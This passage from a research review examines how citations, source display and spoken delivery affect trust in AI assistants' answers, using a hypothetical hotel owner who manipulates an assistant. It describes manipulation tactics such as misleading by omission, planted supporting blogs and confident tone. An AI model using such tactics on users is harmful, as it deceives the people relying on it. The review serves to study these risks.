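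This is a mild test of that conclusion because the other links in the answer still worked, and participants had to click the bad one to discover the problem. The loss from a broken link could plausibly be as large as about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references add. The estimate for irrelevant pages is so uncertain that the loss could exceed the whole gain from references. The experiment did not include answers whose links were all bad.

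Google's answer about how governments can fight inflation included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer and two others. They had no significant effect on trust in Google's answer about adult vaccines, which also misreported its source. Both errors were unintentional, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

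### When readers can see a mismatch

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from a public site where users put a question to two anonymous AI systems and pick the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning.

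These are correlations, and the votes measure preference, not trust. Longer answers also won more often, and a system that searches more widely may produce both a better answer and more stray citations. Still, if users routinely compared claims with their sources, the two coefficients would probably not be so close.

Expert readers, by contrast, tended to prefer answers with fewer citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in the variety of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, judges penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, a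 fault visible without opening any source. The judges in both sets had access to the sources. Every answer had at least one citation, so these results cannot rule out that experts trust an answer with citations more than one with none.

Making the evidence easier to see can also help people without such expertise. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. Users can hover over a figure in its answer, such as the share of shoppers who abandoned their carts, to see the steps that produced it. In an experiment with 90 people where every claim was correct, participants rated claims with these citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In another 90-person experiment, where some claims contained planted errors, participants rated the wrong claims as less accurate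 when citations were present.

A citation that shows readers the relevant evidence can therefore lower their trust in a wrong claim, contrary to the second premise. The premise is most plausible for ordinary links, which look much the same whatever they lead to. But the panel helps only if its contents are accurate, and someone who controls the assistant could falsify the panel as well as the answer.

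### A sidebar that may have changed opinions

Citations could also affect what people believe about a subject without affecting how they rate the answer. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people used a chatbot to research a controversial proposal, such as universal health care in the United States, and write a short essay about it. Every version of the chatbot drew on web sources, but one did not show them. The other four showed them in an expandable list, in cards that appeared on hovering, in a footer, or in a sidebar aligned with the text.

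None of the four layouts had a significant overall effect on how credible people found the chatbot or how satisfied they were with it. This is weak evidence against the first premise because each version had only about 80 participants. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, far larger than the effect of citations in the two experiments on trust. In the sidebar version, however, rated credibility rose with the number of citations.

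The sidebar was also the only layout that significantly increased users' agreement with the proposals between the start and end of the task. He and Liu suggest that keeping sources visible beside the text may make it more persuasive. A layout that changes opinions without making the chatbot seem more credible would be useful to a manipulator, because users would have little reason to suspect its influence.

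There are several reasons for caution about this result:

- **The size of the effect is unclear.** The model lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, so its main estimate (1.89) appears to describe a conversation with no citations at all. The estimate shrinks by 0.06 with each citation and would reach zero after about 30, although this trend was not statistically significant.
- **The analysis holds some consequences of the layout constant.** It adjusts for how often people hovered over sources, for instance. People hovered about 24 times with the sidebar and 4 times with the expandable list, so the adjustment could distort the estimate.
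- **The researchers examined many outcomes.** With nine ratings, four layouts and additional tests for the number of citations, a few results would fall below p = 0.05 by chance.
- **Agreement with a proposal is not agreement with the chatbot.** A user could move towards universal health care after reading an answer that argued against it.

The sidebar also made people feel they had learned less, at least when there were few citations. The experiment is a reason to study layout further, but it does not establish that a sidebar persuades people.

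### From higher trust to greater reliance

The argument depends on people following manipulated answers more often, and a higher trust rating does not show that they would. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues only rated the answers. Li and Aral measured willingness to share, which is closer to behaviour but still an intention.

Even if trust did determine reliance, the observed increases would change few decisions. Suppose people's trust follows a bell curve and everyone above some threshold follows the advice. If half of them would follow it without citations, an increase in trust of a sixth of a standard deviation would raise the share to about 57%. If 90% would follow it without citations, the share would rise to about 93%. The smaller increase that Li and Aral found would raise 50% to about 53%. For comparison, the persuasive wording in the bookshop experiment roughly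 tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

However, Kim and colleagues found that source links reduced overreliance on wrong answers, which a manipulator would not want. But their participants were answering factual questions, which a source can settle. A page about a Lisbon hotel can't show that the hotel is the best choice for a particular traveller.

### When citations would pay off for a manipulator

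Adding citations has a cost for a manipulator, because they give the reader something to check. If a share p of readers check, citations raise average trust as long as

(1 − p) × gain among those who don't check > p × loss among those who do

Ding and colleagues found that unopened citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, while answers with random citations that people checked scored 0.18 points lower than answers with none. As a rough estimate, even irrelevant citations would therefore raise average trust unless more than about two thirds of readers checked them. The true loss of trust from checking could be smaller if the people who checked were already distrustful. It could also be much larger, because reading the page and realising that the assistant made something up is more damaging than seeing an odd web address, and may lead a reader to stop using the assistant.

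The gain also depends on whether other assistants provide citations. If they all do, a manipulated answer with citations has no advantage over an honest one. The manipulator would then include citations mainly because an answer without them would stand out.

A careful manipulator can avoid most of the risk by misleading by omission and citing sources that do support what the answer states. The argument would then not need its second premise, or even its third, because a traveller who opened every link might trust the recommendation more than before.

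## How often people open cited sources, and what they gain

Links to sources protect a reader only if the reader opens them and the linked pages reveal the problem. Browsing records show how often people open these links in everyday life, and experiments with wrong answers show what they gain from doing so.

### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they ran about 69,000 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people opened a source cited in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. They opened an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Participants who saw any summaries saw about 24 that month on average. At a rate of 1%, they would open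 a cited source about once every four months.

The 1% figure is approximate. Pew counted a click when the next address a person visited matched one of the first three links in the summary, so it missed clicks on any later links. It also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, and Google could have changed them by then. But Pew may have overcounted too, because when a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, it credited the click to the summary. Even if the true rate were two or three times as high, it would still be very low.

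Pew's comparison can't show that the summaries kept people from clicking, because Google produced them for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and someone who types a full question may want only a short answer. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. For two weeks in early 2026, their browser extension hid AI summaries from 374 randomly chosen Americans and moved the other results up, while 396 others saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. With the summary, 72% of these searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike.

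These clicks include ordinary search results as well as cited sources, so they don't measure how often people check a citation. They still matter for manipulation because a traveller who scrolls past a slanted summary and opens a few ordinary results may find hotels that the summary left out. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen's later account of the experiment, adds that people who clicked through after seeing a summary spent about as long on the websites as people who had seen none, so by that measure the remaining visits were no more thorough.

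A low click rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Someone who asks which time zone Lisbon is in has little reason to open a source, and more than half of the searches led to no outside website even when the extension hid the summary. The records also don't show which summaries were wrong, so they can't be used to count the errors people missed by not opening sources.

### What people say they do

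People say they click the links in AI answers far more often than researchers observe them doing so. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% said they always or often click these links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative British study by the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, an association of online publishers. In that study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site. The share was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

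| Evidence | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Logged | People opened a cited source on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary |
| Agarwal and Sen, US | Logged | 28% of searches with an AI summary led to some outside website, cited or not |
| Reuters Institute, six countries | Self-reported | 33% always or often click links in AI answers |
| Ipsos, reported by Reeves, UK | Self-reported | 34% would click at least one media link when Google shows an AI summary |

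Some of these figures are shares of people and others are shares of visits, and it is easier to say one would click a link than to click it. The two logged figures also differ, because Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click that followed a desktop search, while Pew looked only at the next page visited. But these differences in definition don't easily explain the whole gap between logs and self-reports. If the 33% in the Reuters Institute's survey opened a source after every second answer, and nobody else ever did, people would open sources after about 17% of answers.

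Self-reports are more useful for suggesting who checks and why. In the Ipsos study, about a third of users said they felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and the same share said so when they completely trusted it. If this holds for actual clicks, a manipulator could discourage checking by citing a well-known newspaper. About a quarter of monthly AI Mode users said they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves, who writes from the publishers' side, concludes that habitual use makes people stop there. The difference could also arise because people who are satisfied with AI answers use AI Mode more often.

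### Links under right and wrong answers

To measure what people gain from sources, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues had this information in their 308-person experiment, which measured reliance on honest errors. Each question had two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When an answer came with sources, participants saw links to three real web pages, and the researchers asked them not to search anywhere else.

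| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither explanation nor sources | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to agree with right and wrong answers alike. Commercial assistants usually provide both sources and explanations. People agreed with wrong answers that had both almost as often as with wrong answers that had neither, so the sources did little more than offset the effect of the explanation. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because of the choice of questions, since participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones when neither came with sources or an explanation.

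Each of the 308 participants saw four answers with links. They opened at least one source for 318 of the 1,232 answers, or 26%. Of the participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every answer. Those 45 people, about one participant in seven, account for more than half of the 318 cases.

People were not noticeably more likely to open a source when the answer was wrong, which is when checking would have helped most. They opened one for 154 of the 616 wrong answers with links (25%) and 164 of the 616 right ones (27%). They opened sources for 28% of answers without an explanation and about 24% of those with one, so explanations may have discouraged checking, though this difference could be due to chance.

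People may check sources more often when they are being watched. In a study of 16 people who used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher on a video call, participants checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them. Many had asked for the sources after the researchers showed them example prompts, so the rate is weak evidence of what people do alone.

### What people gained by looking

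Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still answered wrongly. The numbers for the 616 wrong answers with links are as follows:

- **Opened a source:** 154 cases, of which 37.0%, or 57, ended in a correct answer.
- **Opened nothing:** 462 cases, of which 24.2%, or 112, ended in a correct answer.
- **Together:** 169 correct answers out of 616, or about 27%.

For the 616 wrong answers without links, people were correct in 120 cases (19.5%). Providing links was therefore associated with 49 more correct answers. If people had opened a source every time and done as well as those who chose to, they would have given about 228 correct answers and still been wrong in the other 388 cases.

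Kim and colleagues found that the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, though they could not verify every statement. But they had picked three pages at random from the five to ten that an AI search engine returned, so a particular page may not have settled the question. The question about Brazil, for example, would require two population figures and a division. People who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, compared with about one minute for those who didn't, which leaves little time to search a long page.

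People sometimes correct an AI's mistake by checking its sources. In the smaller study, ChatGPT had to calculate how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square, and it assumed the wrong board size. One participant first accepted the answer, then checked the sources, noticed the error and gave the correct number.

The comparison with right answers shows whether the people who looked were more discerning or just rejected more answers. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the published figures give these values of d':

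| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |
| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |

People who opened no sources could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who did open sources rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, whereas greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of both. These values are rough because they pool many people's answers, and they measure how well people spotted errors, not manipulation.

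People chose whether to open a source, so opening one may not have caused the whole gap between 24.2% and 37.0%. Careful people may both open more sources and reason better about what they already know. The gap could also understate the benefit if people opened sources mainly when they had no idea of the answer.

Because links were assigned at random, it is possible to check whether they helped only the people who opened them. If so, the overall gain of 8 percentage points would come entirely from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link, and accuracy in those cases would have risen by about 32 points, from 5% to 37%. A starting accuracy of 5% is hard to believe for questions with two possible answers. More likely, unopened links also had some effect, for example by making people think for longer, or chance enlarged the gain.

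The benefit is much smaller at everyday click rates. If people open a source for 1% of wrong answers, and opening it makes them 13 percentage points more likely to reject the answer, links would lead them to reject about 1 more wrong answer in every 800. With the higher estimate of 32 points, they would reject about 1 more in every 300. People presumably open sources more often when a decision matters, so these figures are a poor guide to medical questions or large purchases.

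### When people can search the whole web

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 participants check a chatbot's answers wherever they liked. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions while viewing the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The chatbot's answers contained working links, and a button below each answer opened Google's results for the question. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

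Participants visited at least one ordinary web page for about 55% of the questions, far above the everyday rate, as one would expect in a paid task with a search button on every page. Visits again varied more between people than between questions, with 82 participants visiting such a page for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to how often people looked, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

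Participants rarely opened the chatbot's own links. They did so roughly 20 times across nearly 1,200 answers, which was about 1% of their visits to ordinary pages. An independent search should be a better defence against manipulation than following the chatbot's links, because whoever controls the chatbot can choose what it cites.

Yet people who visited more web pages were not more likely to answer correctly. They still relied too much on the chatbot. With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people were anchored to the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, and stopped looking once a single page agreed with it. The choice of questions may also have contributed. The researchers chose ones that chatbots get wrong because web pages contradict each other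 or are easy to misread, so a search often turned up support for the wrong answer. People may also have visited more pages when they were struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of looking.

People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot, answered more accurately, so Yazan and colleagues recommend such tools as an alternative way to check. This is weak advice for someone facing a manipulated answer, because the benefit was clear only when the original chatbot was right. People also did no better on questions where they consulted more AI pages than usual, so the kind of person who uses several tools may just be more accurate. A second chatbot may also find the same misleading page as the first.

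The chatbot's tone may have affected how people handled conflicting evidence. A random half of the participants used a version that wrote warmly and with emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer from the chatbot were about twice those of people who used the neutral version (p = 0.03), but their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. With four options, someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

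The sample probably overstates how much people check. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they visited.

### Making sources easier to inspect

If effort keeps people from looking at sources, a better display might help. In *Seeing to Think*, a study of 372 people, He and Liu (2026) compared the four source displays from their earlier essay-writing experiment: an expandable list, hover cards, a footer and a sidebar. Each entry showed the page's title, its website and a snippet of its text, so readers could get some idea of a source without leaving the conversation.

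The hover cards let people check sources without interrupting their work. As answers included more citations, people with the sidebar scored higher on critical thinking in an automated assessment than people with the other displays. But each participant had to cite at least four sources to finish the task, which gave them a reason to look that ordinary users don't have. The study measured how well people used evidence but not whether they caught errors.

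Even academic researchers have trouble checking the sources of AI answers. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use AI tools for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and did not know beforehand that the study was about verification. They often could not tell which sources an answer relied on, and some answers did not accurately reflect the source. ChatGPT sometimes gave no references, sometimes only links and sometimes a separate list. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity listed some sources that they did not refer to in the text, so a reader could open a listed page and find no clear connection to any claim. None of the Gemini users tried its double-check feature, which colour-codes statements by whether a web search supports them.

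Visani Scozzi and colleagues distinguish between checking that a source is authentic and checking that it has authority. A reader may also check whether the source says what the answer claims. Checking authenticity exposes an invented reference, and comparing the answer with its source exposes misreporting, but a page that someone has planted can pass both checks.

### When the cited page supports the manipulation

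Suppose the owner of the Lisbon hotel sets up a travel blog that ranks that hotel first in the city. The assistant finds the blog, repeats the ranking and cites it accurately. A traveller who opens the link sees photographs, a ranking and plausible reasons, all matching the answer. To discover the problem, the traveller would have to find out who runs the blog or compare its ranking with independent guides.

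Opening a cited source could make manipulation more effective if the source was planted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source agreed with 81.7% of right answers, compared with 74.8% for people who opened none. The pages generally supported those answers. A planted page supports a manipulated answer in the same way, and readers who don't know it was planted have no reason to react differently. The researchers also warn that bad sources could make an answer look more trustworthy even when nobody opens them, which fits the evidence that unopened citations raise trust.

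For some of the questions that Yazan and colleagues used, real web pages support a wrong answer because of error or confusion, not because someone planted it. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's answer was Venezuela. Someone who checked Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries would have found Venezuela listed above Colombia. Another question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Researchers had shown this for bottlenose dolphins in 2001, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several web pages describe the elephants as the first.

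Comparing several pages helps only if they are independent. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, the most common theme was agreement between sources. A manipulator could exploit this by planting the same claim on several websites. Three blogs that praise the Lisbon hotel look like three opinions, even if its owner wrote them all.

A manipulated answer can also cite a genuine page. If a city guide praises the hotel's view but warns of noise until three in the morning, the assistant might mention only the view. A traveller who opens the guide would discover the omission only if they read past the sentence about the view. If the assistant leaves out bad reviews, the traveller would have to run a separate search to find them. The AI summaries that Agarwal and Sen tested made people less likely to visit the ordinary search results where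 those reviews might appear.

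## What changes when the answer is heard and no source is shown

A traveller who asks a smart speaker for a hotel in Lisbon usually hears a single recommendation, often without a source. They can't look back at the wording, compare it with other results or click a link. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences by giving people the same words in different forms. They measured how credible people found each answer, not whether people detected manipulation. The researchers planted any errors in the answers, and nobody stood to gain from them.

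### The same words, read and heard

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024, *Journal of Media Psychology*) reports two online experiments in Germany with 399 and 398 participants. The researchers told some participants that they would see results from a new search engine called Yoursearch, and the others that they would hear a new smart speaker of the same name. Readers saw one search result for each question, while listeners heard a recording of the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa.

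Each person received six answers: two about health risks, two about simple facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two about what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

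| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Second experiment, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Errors lowered an answer's credibility less when people heard the answer. This difference was statistically significant in both the first experiment and a preregistered repeat of it.

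The published averages probably exaggerate the difference between reading and hearing in the first experiment. The two figures for accurate answers are identical, as are their standard deviations, and they don't fit the overall averages of 5.44 for readers and 5.66 for listeners. Since half the answers were accurate, the overall averages imply drops of about 0.56 for readers and 0.36 for listeners. In the statistical models, the difference between reading and hearing is about 0.2 points in each experiment, so hearing removed roughly a third of the drop.

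Listeners also gave ratings about 0.2 points higher overall. In signal detection terms, they were more reluctant to mark an answer down and worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Dividing each drop by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of d', about 0.45 for readers and 0.32 for listeners in both experiments. Neither group did well, and even readers gave the inaccurate answers more than 5 out of 7 on average.

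Hearing an answer instead of reading it has a modest effect, but it could matter in practice. Inaccurate answers were rated about a quarter of a standard deviation more credible when heard. Suppose people reject any answer that falls below a fixed level of credibility, and readers reject 20% of inaccurate answers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, listeners using the same level would reject about 14%.

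Neither group could click a link, so the lack of links cannot explain the result. The experiment mainly compares hearing with reading, but it doesn't fully isolate that difference. The two groups believed they were using different kinds of product, and some listeners may have recognised Alexa's voice and had expectations about it. Participants also gave the recordings their full attention, unlike someone who asks a smart speaker a question while cooking. Gaiser and Utz suspect that people evaluate spoken answers even less critically at home.

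### An answer without a source

In the same experiments, the researchers randomly varied whether an answer named a reputable source (such as an official authority), a less reputable one (such as a lifestyle magazine) or none.

| | Reputable source | No source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.65 | 5.37 | −0.28 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.80 | 5.79 | −0.01 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.60 | 5.58 | −0.02 |
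| Second experiment, heard | 5.81 | 5.91 | +0.10 |

In both experiments, listeners found an answer with no source about as credible as one from a reputable source. Readers rated answers without a source as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second. The interaction between source and form did not replicate (p = 0.17), so the experiments do not establish that a missing source matters more in text than in speech.

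The paper's figures leave some doubt about this failure to replicate. Its results table for the second experiment lists p = 0.006 for the extra credibility of spoken answers without a source. That figure and the 0.17 cannot come from the same analysis, because a single term with that p-value would have made the overall test significant too. The table also lists 399 participants instead of 398.

Listeners took account of a source when they heard one. In the first experiment, they rated a spoken answer 0.40 points less credible when it named a less reputable source than when it named a reputable one. A manipulator whose only support is a weak source therefore has a reason to leave it out. The traveller might discount the speaker's Lisbon recommendation if it were credited to the hotel owner's blog, but might treat it like one from the tourist office if no source were named.

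### Voice assistant, chatbot and encyclopedia

A voice assistant differs from a written page in that people hear it and it seems to be talking to them. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tried to separate these two differences by adding a chatbot, which is conversational but written. British participants in two experiments either read what looked like Wikipedia pages, watched ChatGPT type out its answers, or watched a video of Alexa speaking. The content was the same in each form.

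Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors. Some errors were false facts and others were contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you. The researchers swapped which topics had the errors so that the effect of an answer's topic would not be mistaken for the effect of its accuracy.

In both experiments, people found the voice assistant's answers more credible than the encyclopedia's. The next table compares how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

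| Comparison | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia | Worse with voice (p < 0.001) | Worse with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and chatbot | Worse with voice (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.67) |
| Chatbot and encyclopedia | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | Worse with chatbot (p = 0.03) |

The experiments gave consistent results for voice and the encyclopedia but not for the chatbot. Anderl and colleagues conclude that hearing and conversation each make errors harder to spot, which would put the chatbot between the other two. If so, the chatbot differs only slightly from each, and which difference reaches statistical significance in a given experiment could be due to chance. The second experiment also used four topics instead of six, because the questions about wolves and bones had produced odd ratings in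 the first.

Brand names do not seem to explain the results. Half the people in the second experiment saw or heard versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia, and this made no measurable difference. But besides lacking conversation, an encyclopedia has a different layout from a chatbot, shows its text all at once, and may raise different expectations in readers. Anderl and colleagues cite another experiment that found no difference in credibility between ChatGPT, Wikipedia and a plain text layout. They attribute this to that experiment's less conversational presentation of ChatGPT's answers.

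Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots. Yet they found individual answers more credible when they came from a voice assistant or chatbot than when the same answers appeared in an encyclopedia. So if people say in a survey that they distrust voice assistants, that is no evidence that they will doubt what one tells them.

The experiments also provide a little evidence on how often people check facts. When asked afterwards, 44 of 600 people in the first experiment and 50 of 716 in the second said they had looked up facts online, about 7% in each. The share did not differ significantly between the three forms, but with only about 15 such people per form, the researchers could have detected only a large difference. They excluded these people, so the main results describe people who judged the answers unaided.

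### Speech added to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American participants ask what appeared to be an AI system 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the replies, while others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. Everyone could reread the text, so a difference between the groups can't come from listeners being unable to go back over what they heard.

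People who heard the voice rated the replies as slightly more accurate, with about 1.2 times the odds of giving a higher rating. The published margin of error looks far too small given how much participants differed from one another, and it is less than a seventh of the margins in the paper's two companion analyses. With a more realistic margin, the effect would still be statistically significant, but by much less than the paper reports.

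The voice had no significant effect on three other measures: how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong reply, and whether they would check the reply against other sources. The last result gives no sign that a voice discourages checking, but it is based on what people said they would do. With the text answers examined earlier, people opened sources far less often than such statements implied.

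Cohn and colleagues found that a voice can make people more generous in their ratings. They did not compare right replies with wrong ones, so their experiment doesn't show whether a voice also makes errors harder to spot. A spoken answer with text may well be safer than speech alone, because the user can reread the text, but testing this would require a third group that only listened.

### Why a voice might be more believable

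One explanation is that listeners can't reread. In an account of the research for the University of Tübingen, Utz points out that rereading makes it easier to find inconsistencies. The experiments comparing voice with an encyclopedia fit this idea, since some of the planted errors were contradictions within an answer. But the researchers didn't report whether listeners missed contradictions more often than false facts, which would be a more direct test. The second experiment suggests that rereading doesn't fully explain the difference, because people did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia even though both were written.

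A related explanation is that listening uses mental capacity that people would otherwise spend judging the answer. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) base this argument on research into hearing and memory. A listener briefly holds the words in working memory, which can store only a little at once, while making sense of them. Information that conflicts with what the listener already understands takes more effort to process or gets dropped. The argument may apply less to blind people, who tend to understand spoken information better than sighted people do.

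The direct evidence for this second explanation is weak. Gaiser and Utz did not measure mental effort, and they cite research on learning in which spoken material sometimes required less effort than written material. Anderl and colleagues asked people how much mental activity they had put into the task and found no significant difference between voice, chatbot and encyclopedia. Listeners found the information harder to understand, but that usually makes information seem less credible, so it should have made the voice assistant seem less credible too. However, people report their own effort imprecisely, and a better test would give listeners a second task or a replay button.

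The third explanation is social. People generally assume that someone talking to them is telling the truth, and they may assume the same of a machine that talks. Cohn and colleagues found that adding a voice made the system seem more human and more accurate, even when the text stayed on the screen. This is the best evidence that a voice can raise credibility for reasons other than making an answer harder to reread.

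The social explanation works less well for the difference between a voice assistant and a chatbot. Anderl and colleagues asked people how strongly they felt that they were interacting with an intelligent being. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average in the first experiment was 3.41 for the voice assistant, 3.72 for the chatbot and 2.49 for the encyclopedia, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. Conversation produced the feeling with or without a voice, so the feeling cannot explain why people found the voice assistant more credible than the chatbot in the first experiment.

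People who had this feeling more strongly also found the answers more credible, but that is a correlation. The researchers asked about the feeling after all the answers, so people may have described the assistant as more intelligent because they had found it convincing. Anderl and colleagues suggest making a voice sound more mechanical to see whether credibility falls.

Tone of voice may also matter. Ji and colleagues describe experiments in which a speaker's confident or doubtful tone affected how believable listeners found the information, and listeners were less willing to act on an agent's information as its voice rose in pitch. A manipulator could have the assistant describe one Lisbon hotel in a confident tone and the others in a slightly doubtful one, and a written transcript would not show the difference.

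A voice may also persuade more if it suits the listener. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes an experiment with COVID-19 misinformation. Of the participants who had decided against vaccination, 38% changed their minds. Many came to favour vaccination after hearing misinformation from an assistant that they had customised or whose personality resembled theirs. The researchers had not expected this, and a move towards vaccination is not clear evidence that people believed the misinformation.

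### How often voice assistants name a source

In 2019, Amazon's assistant usually gave no source. For *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) had a computer-generated voice ask an Amazon speaker 1,112 questions over two weeks. They took the topics from each day's most popular Google searches and asked about each in four ways, such as "What happened to" and "Can you tell me about". The speaker correctly understood the topic in 777 of the questions it responded to.

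| Source of the response | Share of the 777 responses |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 60.4% |
| Wikipedia | 18.6% |
| None needed, because Alexa had found no information | 14.6% |
| Other named sources, including news organisations | 6.4% |

About 71% of Alexa's responses had no known source, excluding cases where it found nothing. Although the questions were about current events, news organisations supplied only 1.4% of the 777 responses, all from Reuters or *The Washington Post*. The wording "Can you tell me about" produced the most answers from Wikipedia and the fewest with no known source.

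About 72% of the 777 responses were relevant to the question, and more than 99% of the relevant ones were accurate, so a missing source did not usually mean there was an error. Regular users would therefore have learned that answers without a source are normally fine. That is reasonable when nobody is manipulating the answers, but it also means a missing source would give users no reason to suspect a manipulated one.

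A voice assistant also selects which answer to give. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos compare this to Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which takes people straight to the first result. If someone manipulates which answer comes first, a person looking at a page of results may still see the alternatives, but a listener hears only that answer. In the bookshop experiment, unfair descriptions were hard to notice even with all five books on the screen. A listener would have to remember how the assistant had described each book, or might hear about only one.

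These figures cover one assistant from before companies rebuilt their voice products around large language models. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three current voice assistants for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They put 20 false claims to each assistant in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for a script presenting it as fact. ChatGPT Voice repeated the claim in 13 of 60 tests, Google's Gemini Live in 14, and Amazon's Alexa+ in none.

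Most of these failures came from the requests for a script, in which the user asked for false information. ChatGPT and Gemini each complied with 9 or 10 of the 20 (the article is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which assistant). That leaves 3 to 5 failures each on the 40 ordinary and leading questions, which are closer to what an unsuspecting listener would ask. The test measured how often the assistants repeated known falsehoods, but not how often they named a source or whether listeners noticed anything wrong.

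Amazon told Blachez and colleagues that Alexa+ draws on news from organisations including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. Better sources should reduce errors, but they don't protect listeners from manipulation by whoever controls the assistant. They also don't help a listener check an answer unless the assistant says which source it used.

### Knowing whose words the voice is speaking

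Listeners can't tell from a familiar voice who wrote the words. Amazon lets outside developers publish apps for Alexa, and by May 2020 more than 24,000 of these offered news or related content. According to Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, Amazon did not act as a gatekeeper for the news briefings, so unofficial ones by individual developers appeared alongside those from established outlets. The researchers kept such apps switched off during their audit, so the missing sources they counted were in Alexa's own answers.

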